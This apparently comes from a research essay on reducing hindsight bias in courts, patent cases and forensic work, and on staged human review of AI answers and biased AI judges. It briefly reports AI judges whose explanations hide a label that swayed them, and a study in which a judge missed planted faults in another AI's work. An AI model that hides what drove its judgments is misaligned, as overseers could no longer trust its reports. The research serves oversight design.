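Making people think about how things could have turned out differently has been the most consistently successful mental exercise against hindsight bias since Slovic and Fischhoff tried it in 1977. Gordon concludes that it reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

In 1981, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. They then asked all the physicians for their own independent diagnosis. Physicians who had been given one of the two least likely answers were two to three times as likely to favour it as those who had been given none. To test a remedy, in 1988 the researchers asked some neuropsychologists to write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct before giving their estimates. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias than in the groups that gave no reasons.

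Giving reasons for a different answer makes people look for evidence that became less noticeable once they knew the outcome. A clinician who knows that a patient had hepatitis will notice the symptoms that point to it. To give a reason for gout, she has to reconsider the patient's swollen joint.

In 1994, Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers adapted the idea for mock jurors judging an auditor. Asking the jurors to rank the likelihood of several alternative outcomes reduced the bias. Conklin doubts that courts could use this method, because a lawyer is unlikely to get permission to set jurors a written task. But Kamin and Rachlinski's spoken instruction failed, and Gordon infers from this that people have to produce a list for the remedy to work.

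John Anderson and colleagues tried a similar exercise on practising state judges in 1997, and it made no difference. They speculated that judges are so used to reasoning backwards from outcomes that they resist considering hypothetical ones. This is a single result, however. In a 2018 study of a different bias, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden to give reasons for and against treating a witness's old conviction as relevant to his credibility. The exercise slightly reduced bias among the professionals and had no detectable effect on the lay judges, though neither group had shown much bias.

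Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that listing a few alternative outcomes reduced hindsight bias, but listing many increased it. People can quickly think of two or three ways a war could have ended differently. Thinking of more takes effort, and people seem to treat that effort as a sign that no other ending was really possible. This is the reverse of the fluency error in the anagram experiment. A form that asks for ten alternatives could therefore do more harm than one that asks for two.

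### Another ending, or the odds

Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children.

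Participants who read the version with the flood thought a flood had been more likely, and judged the farmer more negligent and blameworthy, than those who read the other version. Few people defend this difference when they notice it. When 84 other people judged both versions side by side, about four in five gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five percentage points of each other.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways to reduce the effect. Some participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning what had happened. Others read both endings and were told which one was real. A third group learned that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

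| Remedy | Effect of the outcome on blame without it (d) | Effect with it (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance first | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Reading both endings | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hearing the expert's figure | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Across this story and a second one about a speeding driver, reading both endings and hearing the expert's figure significantly reduced the effect on estimated risk, negligence and blame. Estimating first did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence or blame. Reading a second ending took participants almost no effort, so Gordon's view that people must write their own list may be too strict.

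The expert's figure worked best on estimates of the risk, probably because it left participants little to estimate. Even so, more than half still put the chance above 5%. An expert who calculates the figure after a flood can also have hindsight bias. Gordon suggests using records of similar cases, such as how often a river has flooded in the past 50 years. That would help with floods and surgical complications, but there may be no such records for an event with no close precedent.

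These experiments mostly compared judgments made after a bad outcome with judgments made after a harmless one, not with those of a foresight group, which judges without knowing the outcome. Two remedies brought judgments about lucky and unlucky people closer together. The experiments provide less evidence about whether either judgment was right, since a quiet season may have made the farmer look more careful than she was.

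### Splitting the trial

If jurors can't ignore an outcome, a court can try to withhold it until they have judged the defendant's conduct. In an ordinary civil trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injuries together. In a bifurcated trial, they first hear only the evidence on conduct, and they hear about the injuries only if they find the defendant liable. Courts also have reasons besides hindsight bias to separate the two. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* cites evidence that jurors let shocking conduct influence how much compensation they award, which should depend on the harm alone.

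Defendants win more often in bifurcated trials, but that alone doesn't show that the verdicts are better. Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, compared mock jurors' judgments with judgments made in foresight in an experiment he described in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants. He adapted the Duluth case for college students. A foresight group made the town's decision, and two groups of mock jurors judged the town's decision after the flood. Only one of the mock-juror groups learned how badly the bakery was damaged.

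| Group | Share against the town |
|---|---|
| Foresight | 41% |
| Bifurcated trial | 54% |
| Ordinary trial | 95% |

Bifurcation removed about three-quarters of the gap between foresight and the ordinary trial. Groebe concludes that bifurcation essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the remaining 13-point difference was not statistically significant. He does not report how many people took part. If each group had 50 people, the true difference could be anything from 6 points in the other direction to 32 points.

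The bias Groebe removed also seems closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias. Jurors in the bifurcated trial still knew that there had been a flood, and the three groups' estimates of its probability did not differ significantly. Groebe hid the severity of the damage, which seems to have affected jurors' willingness to blame the town more than their view of the risk.

Even severity is hard to hide from jurors, because they can guess it. In a second experiment, all of Groebe's jurors read the bifurcated version, which gave no evidence about the actual damage. Some had first read about a flood that did little damage and then described the most likely effect on the bakery. Others had read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and described the worst possible effect. The first group found the town liable 52% of the time and the second 76%.

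Real jurors can guess at an outcome that a court withholds. As Conklin points out, they know that people don't usually sue unless something went wrong, and they may see the plaintiff come into court in a wheelchair. Diamond, Casper and Ostergren (1989), in *Blindfolding the Jury*, describe the same problem with liability insurance, which American courts generally keep from jurors. They asked 192 voters in Illinois to judge a short road-accident case that did not mention insurance, and 24% brought it up themselves. At that rate, a jury of six has about an 80% chance of including someone who thinks of it. Jurors who wrongly assume that an insurer will pay may be worse informed than if the court had told them the truth.

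Diamond and colleagues still think that withholding a fact may be the only option when it becomes so entangled with the rest of the evidence that people can't set it aside. By Fischhoff's explanation of hindsight bias, an outcome is such a fact, because people absorb it into everything else they know. But an outcome can also be informative, as *Hindsight Evidence* argues, and jurors who never hear it can't use it even when they should.

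A trial can also be split between compensation and punishment. Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, had 59 mock juries decide a case about a dangerous product. When the juries considered compensation separately from punishment, their compensation awards varied less and were less often extremely high. The juries deliberated to a unanimous decision, as real ones do, but the experiment concerned the size of awards, not whether people thought the accident was foreseeable.

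### Sequential unmasking

A court can control what an expert witness sees and when, though it can't hide an accident from jurors for long. Sequential unmasking means giving an expert information in stages and recording a judgment at each one. Forensic scientists developed it for evidence that is open to interpretation. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be faint or contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may read it into the unclear data. With sequential unmasking, the analyst records her interpretation of the sample before seeing the suspect's profile. She can change her mind afterwards, but the record will show when she did.

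The English judge Richard Arnold recommended the procedure for patent experts in *Akebia v FibroGen* (2020). According to the Canadian law firm Smart & Biggar, lawyers normally give an expert the patent and the relevant earlier documents at the start. Arnold's order is different:

1. The expert describes what people in the field commonly knew at the relevant date.
2. The expert reads the earlier documents and says what steps would have been obvious to someone trying to solve a given problem.
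3. Only then does the expert read the patent.

By the third stage, the expert has already said whether the invention, or something like it, was an obvious next step. Canadian judges often quote the view that when an expert who has read a patent says "I could have done that", the court should ask, "Why didn't you?" The first two stages give the court a better answer to that question, because the expert has had a chance to do it.

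Under this procedure, lawyers who know the invention still choose the documents and state the problem, and either can reveal the answer, as the request for a salty fishing lure did. In a small field, the best experts may already know the patent. Smart & Biggar acknowledge practical difficulties and cite no experiment on how much the procedure changes experts' opinions.

With sequential unmasking, the court has the expert's early judgment and can rely on it even if the expert's later opinion is biased. Kneer and Skoczeń found that estimating the risk first gave people little protection once they learned the outcome. That doesn't count against sequential unmasking, because they were testing whether an early estimate improves a later one.

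When everyone already knows the outcome, an organisation can give the case to someone who doesn't. Gordon describes an exercise for Israeli intelligence cadets, which she heard about from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps. The cadets receive reports much like those available before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, with the details disguised, and estimate how likely an attack is. Year after year they fail to predict it, although most Israelis consider the original failure to foresee the war a gross blunder.

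This is an anecdote, and it doesn't fully excuse the officers of 1973, because even an unlikely attack can be probable enough to justify calling up reserves. But the exercise lets us count how many trained people foresaw the attack instead of arguing about whether it was foreseeable.

### Strength of evidence and cost

The remedies below are ranked by how well the evidence supports them, strongest first. Withholding the answer comes first because people who have never seen it can't be influenced by it, and decades of experiments with foresight groups show how much this changes their judgments. Bifurcation ranks lower because there is weaker evidence that courts can keep an answer hidden in practice.

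| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment before revealing the answer, as in sequential unmasking | Very strong in principle, but apparently untested in patent cases | Extra time, and someone has to find experts who don't know the answer and prepare material that doesn't reveal it |
| Considering a few other outcomes | Several studies with clinicians, mock jurors and others; no effect on judges in one study | A few minutes, with a risk of making things worse if the list is long |
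| Supplying an independent estimate of the risk | Good results in two stories, from one research team | Good data are scarce, and any error in the figure carries over to the verdict |
| Bifurcation | Mixed; one favourable comparison with foresight, of unknown size | Witnesses may have to testify twice, and jurors lose evidence that may be relevant |
| Warnings that explain what to ignore and why | Two favourable studies, one of them small and the other on outcome bias | Almost free, but they may make people too lenient |
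| Warnings before the facts | One study without a foresight group | The same |
| Plain warnings after the facts | Repeated failures | Almost free, but they may give false reassurance |

The second and third remedies suit different questions. An expert can estimate the yearly chance of a flood, but there is seldom a comparable figure for how likely a skilled person was to think of an invention. In such cases, someone who already knows the answer can at least list two other approaches that would have looked reasonable at the time.

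## How could reviewers of AI record a judgment before they see the answer?

Researchers who study AI advice often use a procedure much like sequential unmasking. A person looks at a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this a classic design in the field. These experiments don't test for hindsight bias either, but they show the drawbacks of making people commit to an answer first, and how much people change that answer after seeing the AI's.

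### Before or after the AI's answer

Two experiments in medicine compared showing people the AI's opinion from the start with showing it only after they had recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion alongside the image. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some used it from the start and others only after answering on their own.

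| Measure | AI shown at the start | AI shown after the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologists: correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists: correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Doctors: average score | 85% | 82% |
| Doctors: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The radiologists' accuracy figures cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree. Those who recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer were misled by slightly fewer of its mistakes but benefited slightly less from its correct answers, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The study had so few radiologists that the 4-point advantage when the AI was wrong could be chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step took no more time.

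Doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI first also did not differ significantly in their scores or times, and both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors scored before consulting the AI. However, those who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, answering first took significantly longer, by 92 seconds per case.

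So making a first judgment adds between zero and 90 seconds per case, and it doesn't clearly improve the final answer. The lack of clear improvement matters less for hindsight bias, because the company mainly needs a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the answer.

People differ greatly in how much they revise a first answer. The radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than they were. After doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial consulted the AI, the scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These doctors had to revise or confirm their answers after reading a summary of where the AI agreed and disagreed with them, whereas the radiologists could move on.

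Delaying the AI's answer also delays its help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), AI support cut the average time to read a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms that readers found from 88% to 97%. Inexperienced readers gained the most, but with AI they correctly cleared 66% of healthy patients, compared with 81% without it (a difference that could be due to chance). *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that chest X-ray reports prefilled by AI made readers more accurate and efficient. For prostate scans, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no overall benefit, and AI swayed less experienced readers more. All three compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether readers would have gained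 as much by seeing the AI's opinion after making their own judgment.

### Steps that make people think first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, such as asking them for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these steps reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such designs failed, especially among participants who dislike effortful thinking.

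Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people who used AI for writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Some had to answer questions about the AI's plan before reviewing its draft. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more demanding. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed were more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less. Combining the two sets of questions seems to have brought no benefit. A company should therefore keep its questions short and not choose them by how much reviewers like them.

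Making people ask for the AI's answer offers little protection if asking is easy. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, participants rarely answered "I don't know" to the film questions, whether they had to request the AI's advice or always saw it.

*Plausibility as Failure* tried to limit hindsight bias by having two analysts judge first. Three evaluators rated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, and the analysts did the same task before reading the evaluators' ratings. This was a sensible precaution, but no other analysts read the ratings first for comparison, so we don't know whether it made a difference. It also couldn't protect the analysts' view of how hard the prompts were, because they had to read the chatbots' answers to rate them.

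### Leaving the decision to someone else

Another option is to keep people's judgments separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. The procedure gave the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, but it required a second person in 22 to 49% of cases.

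But when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. The tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, probably because the same cases mislead both people and AI. When people with AI advice had initially disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Their reluctance to change their minds made them less accurate on average, but it protected them when the AI was wrong. A company that wants people to catch an AI's mistakes may therefore prefer to give them AI advice, even though this is less accurate overall.

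People can also answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer to the whole. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing AI answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance.

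### Do AI judges have the same problem?

Companies already use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems. An AI judge could be useful here, because a company can run it once without the answer and again with it. It is less clear whether an AI judge can ignore an outcome it has seen.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested language models for hindsight bias using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after being told and instructed to set it aside. Fischhoff's participants gave higher estimates after learning the outcome, but four model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave slightly lower ones, perhaps because they overcorrected. Dropping the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates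 by 3.9 points and those of one Gemini setup by 0.9. The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and Jhang does not settle on a cause.

Models seem to have more trouble ignoring outcomes they learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events that had already happened, using only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done no better on these events than on events after their training. It closed only 48% of that performance gap. The gap was larger for models trained to reason step by step, even though almost none of their written reasoning mentioned anything after the cutoff date. A difference in question difficulty does not seem to explain the results, because on the same questions from late 2024, a model that had probably seen the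 outcomes in training did much better than one that had not, although the two were about equally good at forecasting events after both models' training.

Other instructions to judge independently have also failed. Everett and colleagues told their AI system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. When the system had received those answers, its own still fully overlapped with them in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores shift an AI judge's later ones. The researchers tried a warning and step-by-step reasoning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

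Asking an AI judge for its reasons may not reveal its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured answers labelled as expert work but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

Withholding the information is safer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that remove race and gender from a case and pass it to a fresh copy of themselves, which can't be biased by information it never receives. The AI judge in *Counsel* (2026) scores each step of another AI system's work using only the information that system had at the time.

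However, withholding later events also deprives reviewers of useful information. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asked an AI judge to rank the steps in a task by how much they contributed. When the judge saw the whole run instead of only the events up to each step, the steps moved by an average of 3.3 places. Some of this shift reflected useful learning. For example, in a task that required putting a heated mug in a cabinet, the full run helped the judge recognise which earlier steps had made the heating possible.

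An AI judge that sees only the result has a different weakness, because it could easily approve a risky action that happened to do no harm. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in an AI system's work and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. When the fault had not affected the outcome, the judge flagged 45% of the runs, only about 5 percentage points more than when the same runs had no fault.

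Even an AI judge that hasn't seen the answer is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for people, because it may be able to solve the problem itself. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that in one subject, more than 90% of the models could solve about 70% of the questions that people found hardest. Telling models to act like weaker students usually changed their accuracy by less than 1%.

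### A proposal for a staged review

Nobody appears to have tested the procedure proposed below as a whole, but parts of it resemble what some radiologists already do. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), several describe reading an X-ray, forming a preliminary diagnosis, consulting the AI and then returning to the X-ray.

1. The reviewer sees only the task as it stood before the AI solved it. For the database fault, this means the error reports, the logs and notes on the failed attempts. She estimates how many of ten skilled engineers without AI would find the cause within a day. She also lists two or three approaches they would probably try, and estimates the chance that an AI system working on the live database would damage it.
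2. She sees the AI's answer and judges only whether it is correct, using tests and any other information she needs.
3. She returns to her first ratings, changes any that she now thinks are wrong, and gives a reason for each change. The company keeps both versions.

A good reason is a fact about the task that someone else can check, so "the fix uses a test that the database manual recommends" qualifies and "it looks obvious now" does not. The company should use her first estimate of the risk to judge whether letting the AI system work on the database was reasonable, and her revised estimate to plan the next run.

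The reviewers' lists of approaches also help the company judge originality. If three out of ten reviewers listed the AI's approach before seeing it, the company has a rough measure of how obvious it was. Writing the list may affect a reviewer's later ratings, since Lunney and Johnson's students were somewhat more likely to call the patented toothbrush obvious after writing down an idea of their own.

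The reviewer doesn't need to know in the second stage whether a person or an AI system wrote the answer. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) recommend hiding authorship and the AI's reasoning from people who screen ideas for new products, though this recommendation is part of a framework and they did not test it.

### Where a staged review could fail

Some problems are so hard that the reviewer can't form a useful first opinion. A database engineer has no idea how many topologists would find a given proof, and averaging her guess with other engineers' guesses won't help if they all make the same mistake. Berger and colleagues' procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a task in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time. The form should therefore let reviewers say they don't know. For such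 problems, the answer may be the best evidence they will get, as it was for Tullis and Feder's participants, who ranked trivia questions better once they had seen the answers.

Volume is another difficulty. If the first stage takes ten minutes per answer, a company with 1,000 AI answers a day would need 167 hours a day for that stage alone. A random sample of 50 would take about eight hours and would still show how far ratings tend to shift once reviewers see the answer.

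Reviewers could also save time by taking a second look only at cases an AI system flags, as in breast screening. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), people read the scans first and an AI system then flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for another look. These extra readings led to 11 cancer diagnoses, and about 90% took no longer than a routine reading. But people already read every scan in that programme, whereas a company reviewing AI would have to pay for most of its first opinions.

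Reviewers can also learn the answer too early. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists could see in their list of cases which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some used this to decide which cases to read with the AI software, and the researchers had to change their analysis. In a staged review, a file name or the wording of the task could reveal the answer. The company should include some tasks that the AI failed, because otherwise its reviewers will soon realise that every task has a solution. It can do little about famous results, which most specialists will already have heard about.

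Finally, reviewers may anchor on their first judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether the AI was right. But anchoring does not always make people ignore advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who received one piece of advice gave their own first forecasts a weight of only 0.35 to 0.45.

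Anchoring should be less of a problem in a staged review, because the reviewer first rates the task without committing to an answer. But a reviewer who expected two approaches may distrust a third, or defend her original rating out of pride. The company could ask a second person to judge correctness, at extra cost. Recording a first opinion also doesn't guarantee scepticism. Recchia and colleagues' participants did so and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

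### A proposed experiment

We still don't know whether seeing an AI's answer makes reviewers underrate how hard the problem was. The experiment below, which is also a proposal, could settle this for the kinds of tasks it includes.

About 100 skilled people would first try to solve each task without AI in one hour. This would estimate the solving rate to within about 10 percentage points. Three separate groups of reviewers with the same training would then judge whether at least half of such people would solve each task in that time.

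| Group | What reviewers see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | The task | Measures judgment in foresight |
| AI's answer | The task and the AI's answer | Measures the effect of seeing the answer |
| Several candidates | The task and four possible answers in random order, one of them the AI's | Shows whether reviewers must know which answer is right for the effect to occur |

The researchers should tell all three groups that an AI system solved the task. Otherwise, reviewers who see the answer might reasonably rate the task as easier just because they know that something solved it.

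The tasks should include some that most solvers completed and some that most failed. If the AI's answer helps reviewers judge difficulty, more of them should say "yes" for the easier tasks and fewer for the harder ones. If it causes hindsight bias, more should say "yes" for the harder tasks too, and the solving rates would show that they were wrong.

The number of people needed in each group to compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately:

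*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose that 50% of the task-only group and 65% of those who see the AI's answer say "yes" to a hard task:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 166.4

Detecting a gap of 15 points would take 167 reviewers per group, or 501 in all. The average hindsight bias in the later meta-analysis (d = 0.39) would produce a gap of about that size if half of the task-only group said "yes". Detecting a gap of 10 points would take 385 reviewers per group. Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no would reduce the number of reviewers needed, because percentages carry more information.

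The formula covers one comparison with one rating per person. Comparing each of the other two groups with the task-only group at a stricter 2.5% significance level would raise the number to 202 people per group. The researchers should also use at least 20 tasks, since a result from two or three might depend on quirks of those tasks. A fourth group could go through the staged review. If its revised ratings were closer to the true solving rates than those of the group that saw the AI's answer straight away, recording a first judgment would have made the later one more accurate.
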